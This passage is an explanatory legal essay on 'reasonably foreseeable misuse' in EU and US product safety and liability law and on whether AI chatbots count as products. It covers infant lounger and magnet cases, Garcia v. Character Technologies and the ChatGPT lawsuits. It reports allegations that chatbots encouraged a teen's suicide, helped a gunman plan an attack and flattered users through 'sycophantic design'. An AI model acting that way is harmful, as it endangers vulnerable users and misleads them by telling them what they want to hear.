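# Foreseeable misuse in consumer product safety law and its application to AI chatbots

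## How consumer product safety regulation works

Consumer product safety regulation is the body of law that governments use to keep dangerous goods out of people's homes. It covers ordinary products such as toys, ladders, heaters and cots. The companies that make, import and sell these products must look for dangers before selling them, follow up reports of injury afterwards, and act if a product turns out to hurt people. A public authority enforces these duties and can order a product off the market.

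The duties extend beyond correct use. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and small children swallow magnets. Makers can predict much of this behaviour, which lawyers and engineers call reasonably foreseeable misuse. The term means use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The concept developed around physical goods, but it now raises questions for AI chatbots too, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat them as covered by EU product safety law.

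### Regulation and liability

Two bodies of law deal with dangerous products. Safety regulation sets duties that companies owe to the public. An authority enforces these duties and can step in before anyone gets hurt. Under product liability law, an injured person or a bereaved family sues the maker or seller for compensation.

Field (2025), in *Parents, Distributor Settle Suit Over Baby Lounger Death*, reported on a typical liability case in which a Texas couple sued the distributor of an infant lounger, a cushion on which a baby lies, alleging that their seven-month-old daughter died after falling out of it. The two sides settled. A few weeks later, Mattel, which owns the Fisher-Price brand, settled several suits over infant deaths in a baby sleeper, one of them shortly before jury selection, according to Claims Journal (2025). Settlements like these resolve the claims of particular families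 but do not, by themselves, remove the products from people's homes.

Product safety regulation and product liability law operate in parallel. Under Article 43 of the EU's general product safety regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), an authority's decision to restrict or recall a product does not affect the assessment of liability under national law. A recall does not settle who owes damages to whom, and a court can find a maker liable for a product that no authority has examined.

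Foreseeable misuse matters in both systems for much the same reason. After an accident, the manufacturer's obvious defense is that the customer misused the product. If that defense always worked, a manufacturer could protect itself with a leaflet forbidding every dangerous use, however common. Regulators therefore judge a product by how people will actually use it, and courts in many legal systems ask whether the manufacturer should have foreseen the misuse before they accept the defense.

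### Harm, hazard, risk and intended use

The vocabulary comes from engineering. ISO and the IEC, two worldwide federations of national standards bodies, publish a guide for the people who draft safety standards: ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. Its main terms are these:

- **Harm** is injury or other damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm.
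- **Risk** is the probability that harm occurs, combined with the severity of that harm.
- **Intended use** is use in line with the information that comes with the product or, where there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage.

The probability part of risk depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether anyone can then avoid or limit the harm. With a soft infant cushion, the hazard is a surface that can cover a baby's nose and mouth. The probability of harm depends on how often babies sleep on the cushion, how often one ends up face down, and whether the baby can turn its head or an adult is awake to notice.

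Article 3 of the European Union regulation has almost the same definition of risk, but does not separately define hazard, harm or intended use. It is also narrower than Guide 51 because it does not cover damage to property or the environment. It defines a "safe product" as one that, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, presents no risk or only minimal and acceptable risks to the health and safety of consumers.

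Both texts allow a safe product to carry some risk. A kitchen knife sharp enough to cut food, for example, can also cut a person. Under Guide 51, a product is safe if the remaining risk is tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends partly on society's current values.

Suppliers have a lot of control over what counts as a product's intended use, because they write the manual and the label. If the safety duty covered only intended use, each company could set the limits of its own responsibility.

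### The American and European regimes

The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) is the older of the two model regimes. Congress justified it by finding that users often cannot anticipate products' risks or protect themselves adequately, because products are complex and people's abilities differ. The Act created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which has five seats that the president fills with the Senate's consent. The agency is small for its job. Baiocco and Stone (2024), in *Product Brief*, put its staff at about 500 and its 2024 budget at $212.6 million.

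The CPSC's independence from the White House has also shrunk. Under the Act, the president may remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the main precedent behind such protections. In the CPSC's *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman Regarding the Supreme Court's Decision* (2026), Feldman welcomed the ruling and predicted that a lawsuit by former commissioners would end quickly.

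The Commission can set mandatory standards for particular kinds of product and can ban some products outright. For everything else, it depends heavily on information it receives after products are sold. A company must report immediately if it learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or of an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Baiocco and Stone note that the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, although a company may first investigate, normally for no more than ten days. If the Commission finds a substantial hazard, it can, after offering a hearing, order the company to stop distributing the product, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product.

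The European Union regulation has applied since 13 December 2024, when it replaced a 2001 directive. Its general safety requirement allows companies to place only safe products on the market. This requirement covers consumer products and risks that no more specific EU law addresses, but it does not apply to medicines or food. Before sale, every manufacturer must carry out an internal risk analysis and draw up technical documentation, which it must keep up to date and available to the authorities for ten years. After sale, it must provide a channel for consumer complaints, investigate those about safety, and notify the authorities of accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules and share warnings through Safety Gate, an EU-wide alert system.

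European manufacturers must consider the dangers of almost any consumer product before they first sell it. The US Consumer Product Safety Act imposes no general duty that broad. Where the Consumer Product Safety Commission has not written a standard for a type of product, regulation depends largely on dangers discovered after the product is sold.

### An infant lounger from first sale to new standard

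The Boppy Newborn Lounger went through the whole American regulatory cycle. It was a padded cushion about 23 inches long and 7 inches high that cost between $30 and $44. The company sold about 3.3 million of them between January 2004 and September 2021, according to CPSC's recall notice, *The Boppy Company Recalls Over 3 Million Original Newborn Loungers* (2021). Boppy did not market the lounger for sleep, and the product carried warnings against unsupervised use.

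A hazard analysis based on ISO/IEC Guide 51 has five steps. The analyst identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones; sets out the intended use and the foreseeable misuse; identifies the hazards; estimates and evaluates the risk from each; and reduces any risk that is not tolerable. An analyst assessing a lounger would find the problem by the second step. Newborns sleep most of the day and their parents are short of sleep, so some babies will doze off on the cushion and some parents will put them down on it for the night. American law did not require Boppy to write such an analysis. CPSC had banned cushions loosely filled with beads or pellets in 1992, but its *Safety Standard for Infant Support Cushions* (2024) records that no voluntary or mandatory standard existed for the wider category.

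The eight deaths in the recall notice occurred between December 2015 and June 2020. The lounger had been on sale for nearly twelve years before the first. Eight reported deaths among 3.3 million loungers is about one for every 400,000 sold, far too few for a family, a doctor or a shop to notice a pattern. Somebody has to gather the reports in one place, and the Commission does this using death certificates, medical examiners' reports, complaints, news stories, reports from companies and records from a sample of hospitals.

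In October 2020, according to PIRG's *What to know about today's baby product recall*, the Commission warned parents not to let babies sleep on loungers or nursing pillows and announced that it was investigating the whole class of products. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *3.3M baby cushions are recalled after 8 reported infant deaths* reports that the recall followed nearly a year later. Boppy offered refunds. Robert Adler, then the Commission's acting chairman, argued that the loungers were too risky to stay on sale because infants sleep so much, "even in products not intended for sleep". A Boppy spokesperson pointed to the product's intended use, answering that the company had not marketed the lounger for sleep.

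The recall did not get every lounger out of use, since it depended on owners hearing about it and acting on it. Two more infants died on Boppy loungers in October and November 2021, and CPSC (2023) reported that it and the company had sent numerous requests to Facebook Marketplace and other sites to remove second-hand listings.

The Commission then returned to the first step of the cycle and wrote the missing standard. It had counted at least 79 deaths on infant support cushions of all makes from 2010 to 2022. The new rule, in force since May 2025, sets requirements for firmness and surface angles and requires a prominent warning label. Several manufacturers objected that cushion designs vary too widely for one set of requirements. The CPSC replied that babies get hurt in similar ways across the designs, and that caregivers' use of the cushions for sleep is "reasonably foreseeable" even though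 the cushions are not meant for it. Heroes Technology, another lounger maker, challenged the rule in court, and in August the D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, denied its petition.

The Commission had less success when it proceeded against a single company. An administrative law judge dismissed its case against Leachco, a third lounger maker. The Commission vacated that decision but closed the case anyway, citing its limited resources, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC Pivots in the Name of Pragmatism* (2026). More than nine years passed between the first death in the recall notice and a binding standard, even though the product was a cushion with one main hazard and one obvious misuse.

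### What a general-purpose assistant consists of

A general-purpose assistant is a conversational AI system that a company offers to the public for open-ended tasks. The best-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each is built around a model, a very large set of numbers that the developer has adjusted, using huge amounts of text and other examples, until the model produces useful replies. The company that offers the assistant, the provider, adds other parts. Instructions that users do not normally see go in ahead of the conversation and set the assistant's tone and limits. Filters check what the user writes and what the model produces, and can block either. A memory feature carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. The app or website is the only part the user sees directly. A dangerous reply can come from any of these parts, and the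 provider can often correct it without changing the model.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, whether the question comes from two people or from one person asking twice. The model builds its answer a fragment of a word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks among the likelier ones partly at random. The provider runs the model on servers it owns or rents, so the user has an account and an app but never possesses the model. The provider can therefore replace the model, rewrite the hidden instructions or tighten a filter at any time, for all users or only some, and the user may not notice.

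Hazard analysis is hard for AI chatbots because their outputs are open-ended. An analyst can list the main ways a baby might be harmed on a cushion, but nobody can list in advance everything a chatbot might produce. The same chatbot may draft a cover letter, suggest a dose of medicine and answer someone in despair.

Software updates make products harder to regulate after sale. A lounger from 2004 was still much the same object in 2015, so an investigator could examine it after an injury report and the company could recall it, but an AI assistant may change within a month of giving a harmful answer. An update can remove a danger from every user's assistant within hours, which no cushion recall could do. It can also introduce a new danger just as quickly, long after the provider finished its safety analysis.

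## Whether a chatbot is a product in law

Companies' duties to analyse hazards, report injuries and recall goods apply only to things that the law counts as products. EU safety law, US safety law and liability law each define "product" differently, so an AI assistant can be a product under one and not under another.

### EU safety law

Article 3 of the European Union regulation defines a product as "any item" that a business supplies to consumers, or that consumers are likely to use even if the business meant it for someone else. The definition applies whether or not the consumer pays, and it includes items supplied as part of a service.

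Most of this fits an assistant easily. The free version of ChatGPT counts as much as the paid one, and so does a tool built for offices if people will predictably use it at home. A provider in California has to comply once it targets consumers in an EU country. The difficulty is the word "item", which the regulation does not define.

Lawyers first read the word "product" narrowly. According to *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, a briefing by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the general consensus was that the regulation, like the directive before it, dealt with physical products. Software mattered only as a component that affected a physical product's safety. The European Commission rejected this reading in a question-and-answer document of 27 November 2024, about two weeks before the regulation began to apply.

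The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework*, published in the EU's Official Journal on 21 November 2025, say that "any item" in the definition of a product covers intangible as well as tangible things, including apps and software products, "including for example chatbots". Drawing on the World Health Organization's definition of health, the Commission counts mental harm among the risks that can make a product unsafe. It says a product's design and foreseen use should not endanger consumers' cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

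For assistants, the mental health passage matters as much as the mention of chatbots, because text does harm through what it leads readers to believe, feel and do. If safety meant only physical safety, an authority examining an assistant could consider little beyond bad advice that leads to physical injury or death.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) doubts that the legislature meant to include pure software, calling its inclusion "questionable in view of the legislative process". The firm did not develop the objection, but parts of the regulation support it because they make little sense for a program on a remote server. Manufacturers must put a type, batch or serial number on the product, its packaging or an accompanying document. An assessor must consider the product's composition and packaging, and a recall means getting the product back.

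Other parts of the text support the Commission's position. Article 6 requires an assessor to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where the product's nature calls for it. It also refers to "non-embedded items" that determine or change how another product works, and the obvious example is a separately downloaded app. If software is an item in Article 6, it is hard to see why it should not be one in Article 3. A sceptic could answer that Article 6 is meant for software that acts on another product, such as a heater, whereas an assistant in a browser acts only on the user. The Commission's argument seems slightly stronger, but not by enough to predict how a court would rule.

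The guidelines do not bind that court. The European Commission states in them that only the legislation has legal force and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. They will still carry weight in practice. Noerr's *New Commission guidelines on the GPSR* (2025), a German law firm's commentary, predicts that national authorities will use them to help interpret the regulation. Under Article 8 of the regulation, an assessor must also take account of any Commission guidelines on safety assessment where no recognised standard creates a presumption of safety. Article 8 gives more support to the passage on mental health, which is about how to judge safety, than to the mention of chatbots, which is about what the regulation covers.

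A provider might also argue that it sells a service, since the regulation does not cover services as such. The guidelines leave little room for this argument, because they say the regulation covers products that consumers use in the course of a service. One of the Commission's examples is a fitness machine in a gym, which the gym owns and maintains but the customer operates. An assistant works in much the same way, since the provider keeps the model on its servers and the user operates it by typing.

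More specific EU law also takes precedence over the general regulation. The main such law for AI is the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest product requirements apply only to listed high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. Everyday conversation with an assistant mostly falls outside that list. Under the Commission's guidelines, the general regulation covers the safety risks of "low-risk" AI products. The AI Act also places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but it is unsettled how far those duties displace the general safety requirement.

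### US safety law

In the Consumer Product Safety Act, the U.S. Congress defined a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof", produced or distributed for sale to consumers or for their personal use or enjoyment. The Act excludes goods such as cars, food, drugs and pesticides, most of which have their own regulators. Software is not among the exclusions, but Congress wrote the definition in 1972, when hardly any household had a computer.

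A free assistant meets the part of the definition about personal use. It is harder to show that it is an "article", because in ordinary English an article is a physical thing. In ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission (2015), the Federal Circuit, a specialised federal appeals court, held that "articles" in the Tariff Act meant material things. The case concerned digital models for dental aligners that a company had sent into the United States electronically. The court was interpreting a trade statute, so its ruling does not settle the meaning of "article" in the 1972 Act, but a provider resisting the CPSC would surely cite it.

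The CPSC staff report *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* (May 2021) acknowledged that no statute directed or authorised the agency to regulate AI applications specifically. The staff reasoned that because the CPSC may regulate consumer products, it may regulate those with AI "integrated into them". This covers a robot vacuum cleaner or a talking toy with a chatbot inside, but does not settle whether the CPSC may regulate standalone software, such as an assistant that people reach through a website. The report is also weak authority, since every page carries a notice that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it.

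Even if an assistant were an article, the Act's definition of harm might not cover the harms an assistant could cause. The Act defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. Suicide falls under death, and severe depression could qualify as serious illness. But the definition does not mention mental health or include anything like the European Commission's list of anxiety, poor sleep and impaired cognition.

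A court ruling that a chatbot is a product for liability purposes would not close this gap, because judges in liability cases interpret state law, while the CPSC's power depends on the wording of its own Act. *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?* (Rinkerman, 2026), a lawyer's slide presentation, nevertheless lists CPSC oversight among the consequences of treating a chatbot as a product.

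### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In American liability law, whether a chatbot is a product affects what an injured person has to prove. Under strict liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. Strict liability generally does not extend to services, so a person injured by one usually has to prove negligence.

The best-known ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a companion app where they play fictional people and other characters. The app runs on the same kind of model as general-purpose assistants. The defendants, including Google, asked the court to dismiss the case.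 On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, though at that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

Conway had no Florida definition of a product to apply. The legal summary that the state's courts follow gives only examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, so she looked at how other courts had treated less tangible things. Those courts generally do not count ideas, words and images as products. In one case, a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for inspiring a player to stab her son. A Connecticut federal court held that the game was not a product because the alleged harm came from its expressive content.

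Courts distinguish content from the thing that delivers it. A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that its app distracted drivers. A Florida trial court held that the app was a product for the purposes of that claim, which did not concern any idea the app expressed.

Conway sorted Garcia's allegations along the same line. Some concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app's design, alleging that it did not confirm users' ages, lacked reporting mechanisms, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and had characters with human mannerisms such as stuttering. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The conversations may ultimately have done the harm, but she reasoned that they were "only possible because of the alleged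 design defects". On that reasoning, a claimant harmed by a chatbot's words can sue over the app's design.

The feature-by-feature approach came from litigation over social media addiction. In 2023 a federal court in California declined to decide whether whole platforms were products and instead asked whether particular functions were more like tangible property or more like ideas and expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as an extension of this reasoning to standalone AI systems. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* is more cautious and says the ruling left the chatbot's status open. This understates the ruling, since Conway wrote that Character.AI "is a product" for some of the claims. Caution about the ruling's weight is still justified, because a trial judge's ruling on untested allegations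 does not bind other courts.

For a general-purpose assistant, age checks, parental controls and the memory feature would easily count as design features. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, is harder to classify. The National Law Review reports that plaintiffs in California accuse OpenAI of a "sycophantic design". Sycophancy looks like a design feature because the provider's training produces it. But users encounter it only in the chatbot's replies, and a claimant would have to quote those replies to prove it.

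### Speech, service and Section 230

Defendants who argue that product liability law does not cover words can cite Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons, decided in 1991 by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms, and both needed liver transplants. The court refused to hold the book's American publisher strictly liable. It reasoned that product liability law was made for tangible things, and that liability without fault for the ideas in a book could frighten authors and publishers into silence. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the Ninth Circuit distinguished them from books because pilots use them as technical tools, like a compass. It also suggested in passing that software might be a product if it failed to produce the result it was designed for.

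An assistant that wrongly tells someone a mushroom is edible is much like that book. But Putnam had neither written nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas a chatbot provider trains or selects the model, writes its hidden instructions and chooses its filters. The assistant also composes its answer for one person, who may have just described the mushrooms they picked. A claimant can therefore challenge a design choice, such as the lack of a safeguard against identifying wild mushrooms, rather than the false statement itself.

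This reply can apply too broadly, since a lawyer can redescribe almost any bad answer as a missing safeguard. The law professor Eric Goldman makes a similar point in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He calls the line between app defects and expression "illusory" because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He would never classify intangible things as products. He adds that designing an app is a form of expression, and that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech may prevent courts from ordering some of the proposed repairs.

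Goldman's criticism is stronger against some claims than others. A claimant can describe a missing age check without quoting any output, so the line between design and output holds for that claim, but it nearly disappears for a claim about sycophancy. A later Supreme Court decision also weakens his constitutional example. He argued that an app could not be defective for failing to verify ages, because the First Amendment categorically barred the government from requiring such checks online. In June 2025, in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites. The decision does not approve age checks for every chatbot, but it means the First Amendment no longer bars them categorically.

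The free-speech objection would defeat negligence claims as well as product liability claims. In *Garcia* the defendants argued that users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model express anything. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human makes any expressive choice when a company leaves content moderation to an AI tool.

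This is the weakest part of the ruling. Goldman objects that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the real puzzle is who the speaker is. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls the analysis "cursory". A later court could accept these criticisms, treat an assistant's output as protected speech, and still allow claims about age checks or reporting tools. Courts disagree about how far plaintiffs can challenge even a product's design. Goldman points to an Illinois court that rejected claims over addiction to the game platform Roblox, partly because "addictive" seemed to be another word for engaging. By contrast, Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that, in a challenge to a California law on children's feeds, a federal judge told social media companies that algorithms predicting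 what users will find interesting are not protected speech.

Some case law supports the objection that an assistant is a service. Conway cited a California court that had found Facebook "more akin to a service than a product". That court had not considered whether particular features, such as the recommendation algorithm, might be products, so its ruling is compatible with the feature-by-feature approach. A provider that won on this point would defeat strict liability but could still be sued for negligence. Garcia's negligence claim also survived, on the ground that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk of harm.

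Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a powerful defence for social media companies, is a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, in Law360, reports that Meta used this defence after a Los Angeles jury found against it and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta argued that she had been addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms. An assistant's provider has more trouble attributing a reply to a third party, because its own model composes it. The provider could point to the people who wrote the training text or the user who wrote the prompt, but neither wrote the answer. Section 230 looks like the least promising objection to these lawsuits, at least where the assistant does more than repeat a document it has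 found.

### American cases after Garcia

No appeals court reviewed *Garcia*. Rinkerman records that Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early in July 2025, and that the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026. Character Technologies has since gone bankrupt, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Most of the litigation now concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, brought in San Francisco, argue that ChatGPT is a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. California has grouped many such suits before one court through the San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order's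 title describes the plaintiffs' allegations and is not a ruling on them. The group had reached 33 lawsuits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a federal suit over a murder-suicide, OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the case because a similar one was under way in state court. He refused on 13 April 2026, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The strict liability claim therefore continues, but the judge was deciding which court should hear the dispute, not whether ChatGPT is a product.

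Three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University raise the question of whether a chatbot is a product. One of them, *Joshi v. OpenAI*, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. The complaint cites OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a product, though what a company calls its software in its marketing is weak evidence of legal status. It also tries to rebut a Section 230 defence in advance. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all three suits, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. OpenAI is thus asking a court to rule on a general-purpose assistant, whereas *Garcia* concerned role-play with fictional characters.

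The feature-by-feature approach may not save a vague complaint. In February 2025 a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed parents' product claims against YouTube and TikTok in *Bogard v. TikTok*. According to the law firm Dechert, the parents had not clearly identified either the product or the defect, and the judge did not regard the platforms' content moderation processes as subject to product liability law. A complaint that says only that an assistant is "unsafe" could fail because it is similarly vague. Congress could settle by statute whether a chatbot is a product, and the proposed AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products.

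### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly includes software in its definition of a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems, whether the software is stored on the user's device or runs in the cloud. A provider therefore cannot argue that its assistant is not a product because it is intangible or because customers only reach it online. The directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity, but this exception does not cover a free account with a commercial provider.

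The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive. Whether the new rules cover an assistant launched before the cut-off will depend largely on how the Directive treats later updates.

Under the Directive, claimants can recover for death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health. They can also recover for damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work, and for the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. Mason Hayes & Curran single out psychological injury as a new liability risk for software developers. The need for medically recognised damage sets a higher threshold than safety law, where poor sleep can count against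 a product under the European Commission's guidelines. Claimants cannot recover purely financial loss, such as savings lost by following an assistant's investment tip.

Treating software as a product leaves open whether the rules cover the words it produces. According to the Directive's preamble, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. The Court of Justice drew a similar line in 2021, in a case against the Austrian newspaper publisher Krone. A column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its provider would cite that judgment. The injured user would reply that the chatbot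 is software, which the Directive covers, and that giving the time in hours instead of minutes is a malfunction.

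## What counts as foreseeable misuse in law

In disputes about power tools, cars and toys, lawyers worked out which kinds of misuse a maker should expect and what it must do about them.

### The wording of the main rules

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines reasonably foreseeable misuse in terms of "readily predictable human behaviour". According to a note to the definition, this means the behaviour of all types of users, including children, older people and people with disabilities.

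The European Union regulation has much the same effect, although its definition of a safe product doesn't use the word "misuse". The definition covers foreseeable conditions of use, including the actual duration of use. A company that sells a heater meant to run for short periods therefore has to consider people who leave it on all night.

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The reference to other systems is new. The definition matters mostly for the Act's high-risk systems, whose providers must cover such misuse in their risk management, so it has little effect on everyday conversation with an assistant.

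The American rule, 16 CFR 1115.4, does not define misuse. The CPSC wrote it to help companies decide whether a product has a defect that they may need to report. A product can be defective even if it was made exactly as designed. The rule lists eleven factors for deciding whether a risk amounts to a defect, including the product's usefulness, the people exposed to the risk, and the role and foreseeability of consumer misuse. The CPSC added misuse to the list later, after proposing it in a Federal Register notice (2006) along with the obviousness of the risk and the adequacy of warnings.

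| Text | Wording on misuse | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Unintended use that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour" | Guidance for writing safety standards |
| EU product safety regulation | "Normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" | Deciding whether a consumer product is safe |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(13) | Use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable behaviour or interaction with other systems | Mainly risk management for high-risk AI |
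| US rule, 16 CFR 1115.4 | "Consumer misuse" and its foreseeability, as one factor among eleven | Deciding whether a product has a defect |

In the EU, the test for whether a product is dangerous covers foreseeable use, so a product fails if it poses an unacceptable risk when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Under the American rule, the agency must still prove that the product has a defect, and foreseeable misuse is only part of the evidence.

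### From intended use to foreseeable use in American tort law

American product liability law at first covered a narrower range of uses. In Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963), a man was using a combination power tool as a lathe when a piece of wood flew out and struck his head. The California Supreme Court held the maker strictly liable, but In Compliance Magazine notes that this liability applied only to products that were unsafe for their *intended* use.

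The Restatement (Second) of Torts soon took a similar position. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, writes Restatements to summarize American case law, and courts often follow them. Under section 402A, a seller was not liable for injuries from abnormal handling or consumption. Examples included knocking a bottle against a radiator to remove the cap, and a child eating too much candy and falling ill. A seller who gave a warning could also assume that people would read and heed it.

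Car crash cases challenged the intended-use rule. In Evans v. General Motors (1966), a federal appeals court held that a carmaker did not have to design for collisions, because collisions are not part of a car's intended purpose. Two years later, in Larsen v. General Motors, another appeals court held that crashes are a foreseeable part of driving and that carmakers must take reasonable care to limit the injuries. The Larsen view prevailed, and the court that had decided Evans abandoned that ruling in 1977.

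The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998, makes foreseeability part of the definition of a defect. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. Section 2(c) applies the same idea to missing or poor warnings. The comments also drop the old assumption that a warning excuses a dangerous design. Misuse is no longer a complete defense in itself, but according to comment p, it can bear on whether the product was defective, what caused the injury, or how much of the blame the injured person shares.

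Some states, instead of following the Third Restatement, ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI rely on this test.

### Zen Magnets

Zen Magnets sold sets of shiny magnetic balls, each about five millimetres across, for building sculptures and jewellery. The balls exceeded the strength limit for magnets in toys. If a child swallows two, they can pull together through loops of bowel, cut off the blood supply and wear holes in the tissue. The company did not intend anyone to swallow them, and from May 2010 it sold them with warnings.

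CPSC staff began a case against the company in 2012 to seek a recall. They argued that the design was defective because the balls were small, loose and easy to lose, and that no warning could fix this. Dean Metry, the administrative law judge, mostly disagreed. In March 2016 he ruled that swallowing a magnet was misuse and that proper use created "no exposure to danger whatsoever". He ordered a recall only of magnets sold without warnings or presented as suitable for ages 12 and up.

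The Commission overturned him in October 2017 by three votes to one. In CPSC's *Final Decision and Order* (2017), the majority held that a product can be defective "based solely on reasonably foreseeable misuse". It first asked whether the product's characteristics create a risk of injury, including through foreseeable misuse. If they do, and the product could work without them, it is defective. If the product cannot work without them, as a magnet set cannot work without magnetism, the Commission weighs the risk against the product's usefulness.

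Much of the evidence was about how children come to swallow magnets. One expert studied 95 incident reports and could tell what had happened in 55 of them. In 26 of those, an older child had been imitating a mouth piercing. A psychologist testified that this was normal behaviour at that age, and that toddlers normally put shiny things in their mouths. In the 51 reports that showed how the child got the magnets, 69 percent of the children would not have seen a warning, because they got the magnets from a friend or found them lying about. Only two incidents involved Zen's magnets, but the Commission counted injuries from other brands because the balls were functionally identical.

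Acting Chairman Buerkle (2017), dissenting in part in *Opinion of Acting Chairman Ann Marie Buerkle*, pointed out that the rule refers to design defects arising from a product's "operation or use" and mentions misuse only elsewhere. Congress had considered a bill that defined "use" to include foreseeable misuse, then passed the Act without the definition. Buerkle thought this history weakened the majority's reading, although the majority thought it helped. She also compared the magnets with marbles, which can choke a small child but which shops may sell in children's games with a warning on the package.

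Buerkle has a fair point about the wording of that one sentence. But she accepted that the agency can deal with foreseeable misuse by writing safety standards, so she objected mainly to the notice this rule gave companies.

In *Zen Magnets, LLC v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, a federal judge in Colorado accepted in 2018 that the agency had broad latitude in interpreting "defect", but threw out the order because, as the law firm Buchalter reports, one commissioner had shown bias or the reasonable appearance of it. An appeals court reversed the bias ruling in 2020. The CPSC announced a recall of the magnets in August 2021, nine years after its staff had brought the case.

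### Leachco

Leachco, a family company in Oklahoma, sold about 180,000 of its Podster infant loungers from 2009. Leachco warned caregivers not to let a baby sleep on one or leave a baby alone on it. Three babies died after adults used the loungers contrary to these warnings, two at daycare facilities and one in a bed between her parents.

The CPSC's complaint, filed in February 2022, alleged that such use was foreseeable. The lounger was simple and looked harmless. A parent might not want to wake a baby who had dozed off on it, or might be travelling without a safe bed. Leachco answered that any injuries came from misuse or from unauthorised, unintended or unforeseeable use. OpenAI later pleaded this defence in Raine in much the same words.

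In *Memorandum Opinion and Initial Order Denying Relief Sought in the Complaint*, the judge (Young, 2024) agreed with the agency that it was foreseeable that people would use the Podster for sleep, but still ruled against it. He found ample evidence of this use, and the product's designer knew that her own daughter had let her baby sleep on one. He held that the agency also had to show a design flaw that contributed to the danger in a way that a different product would not.

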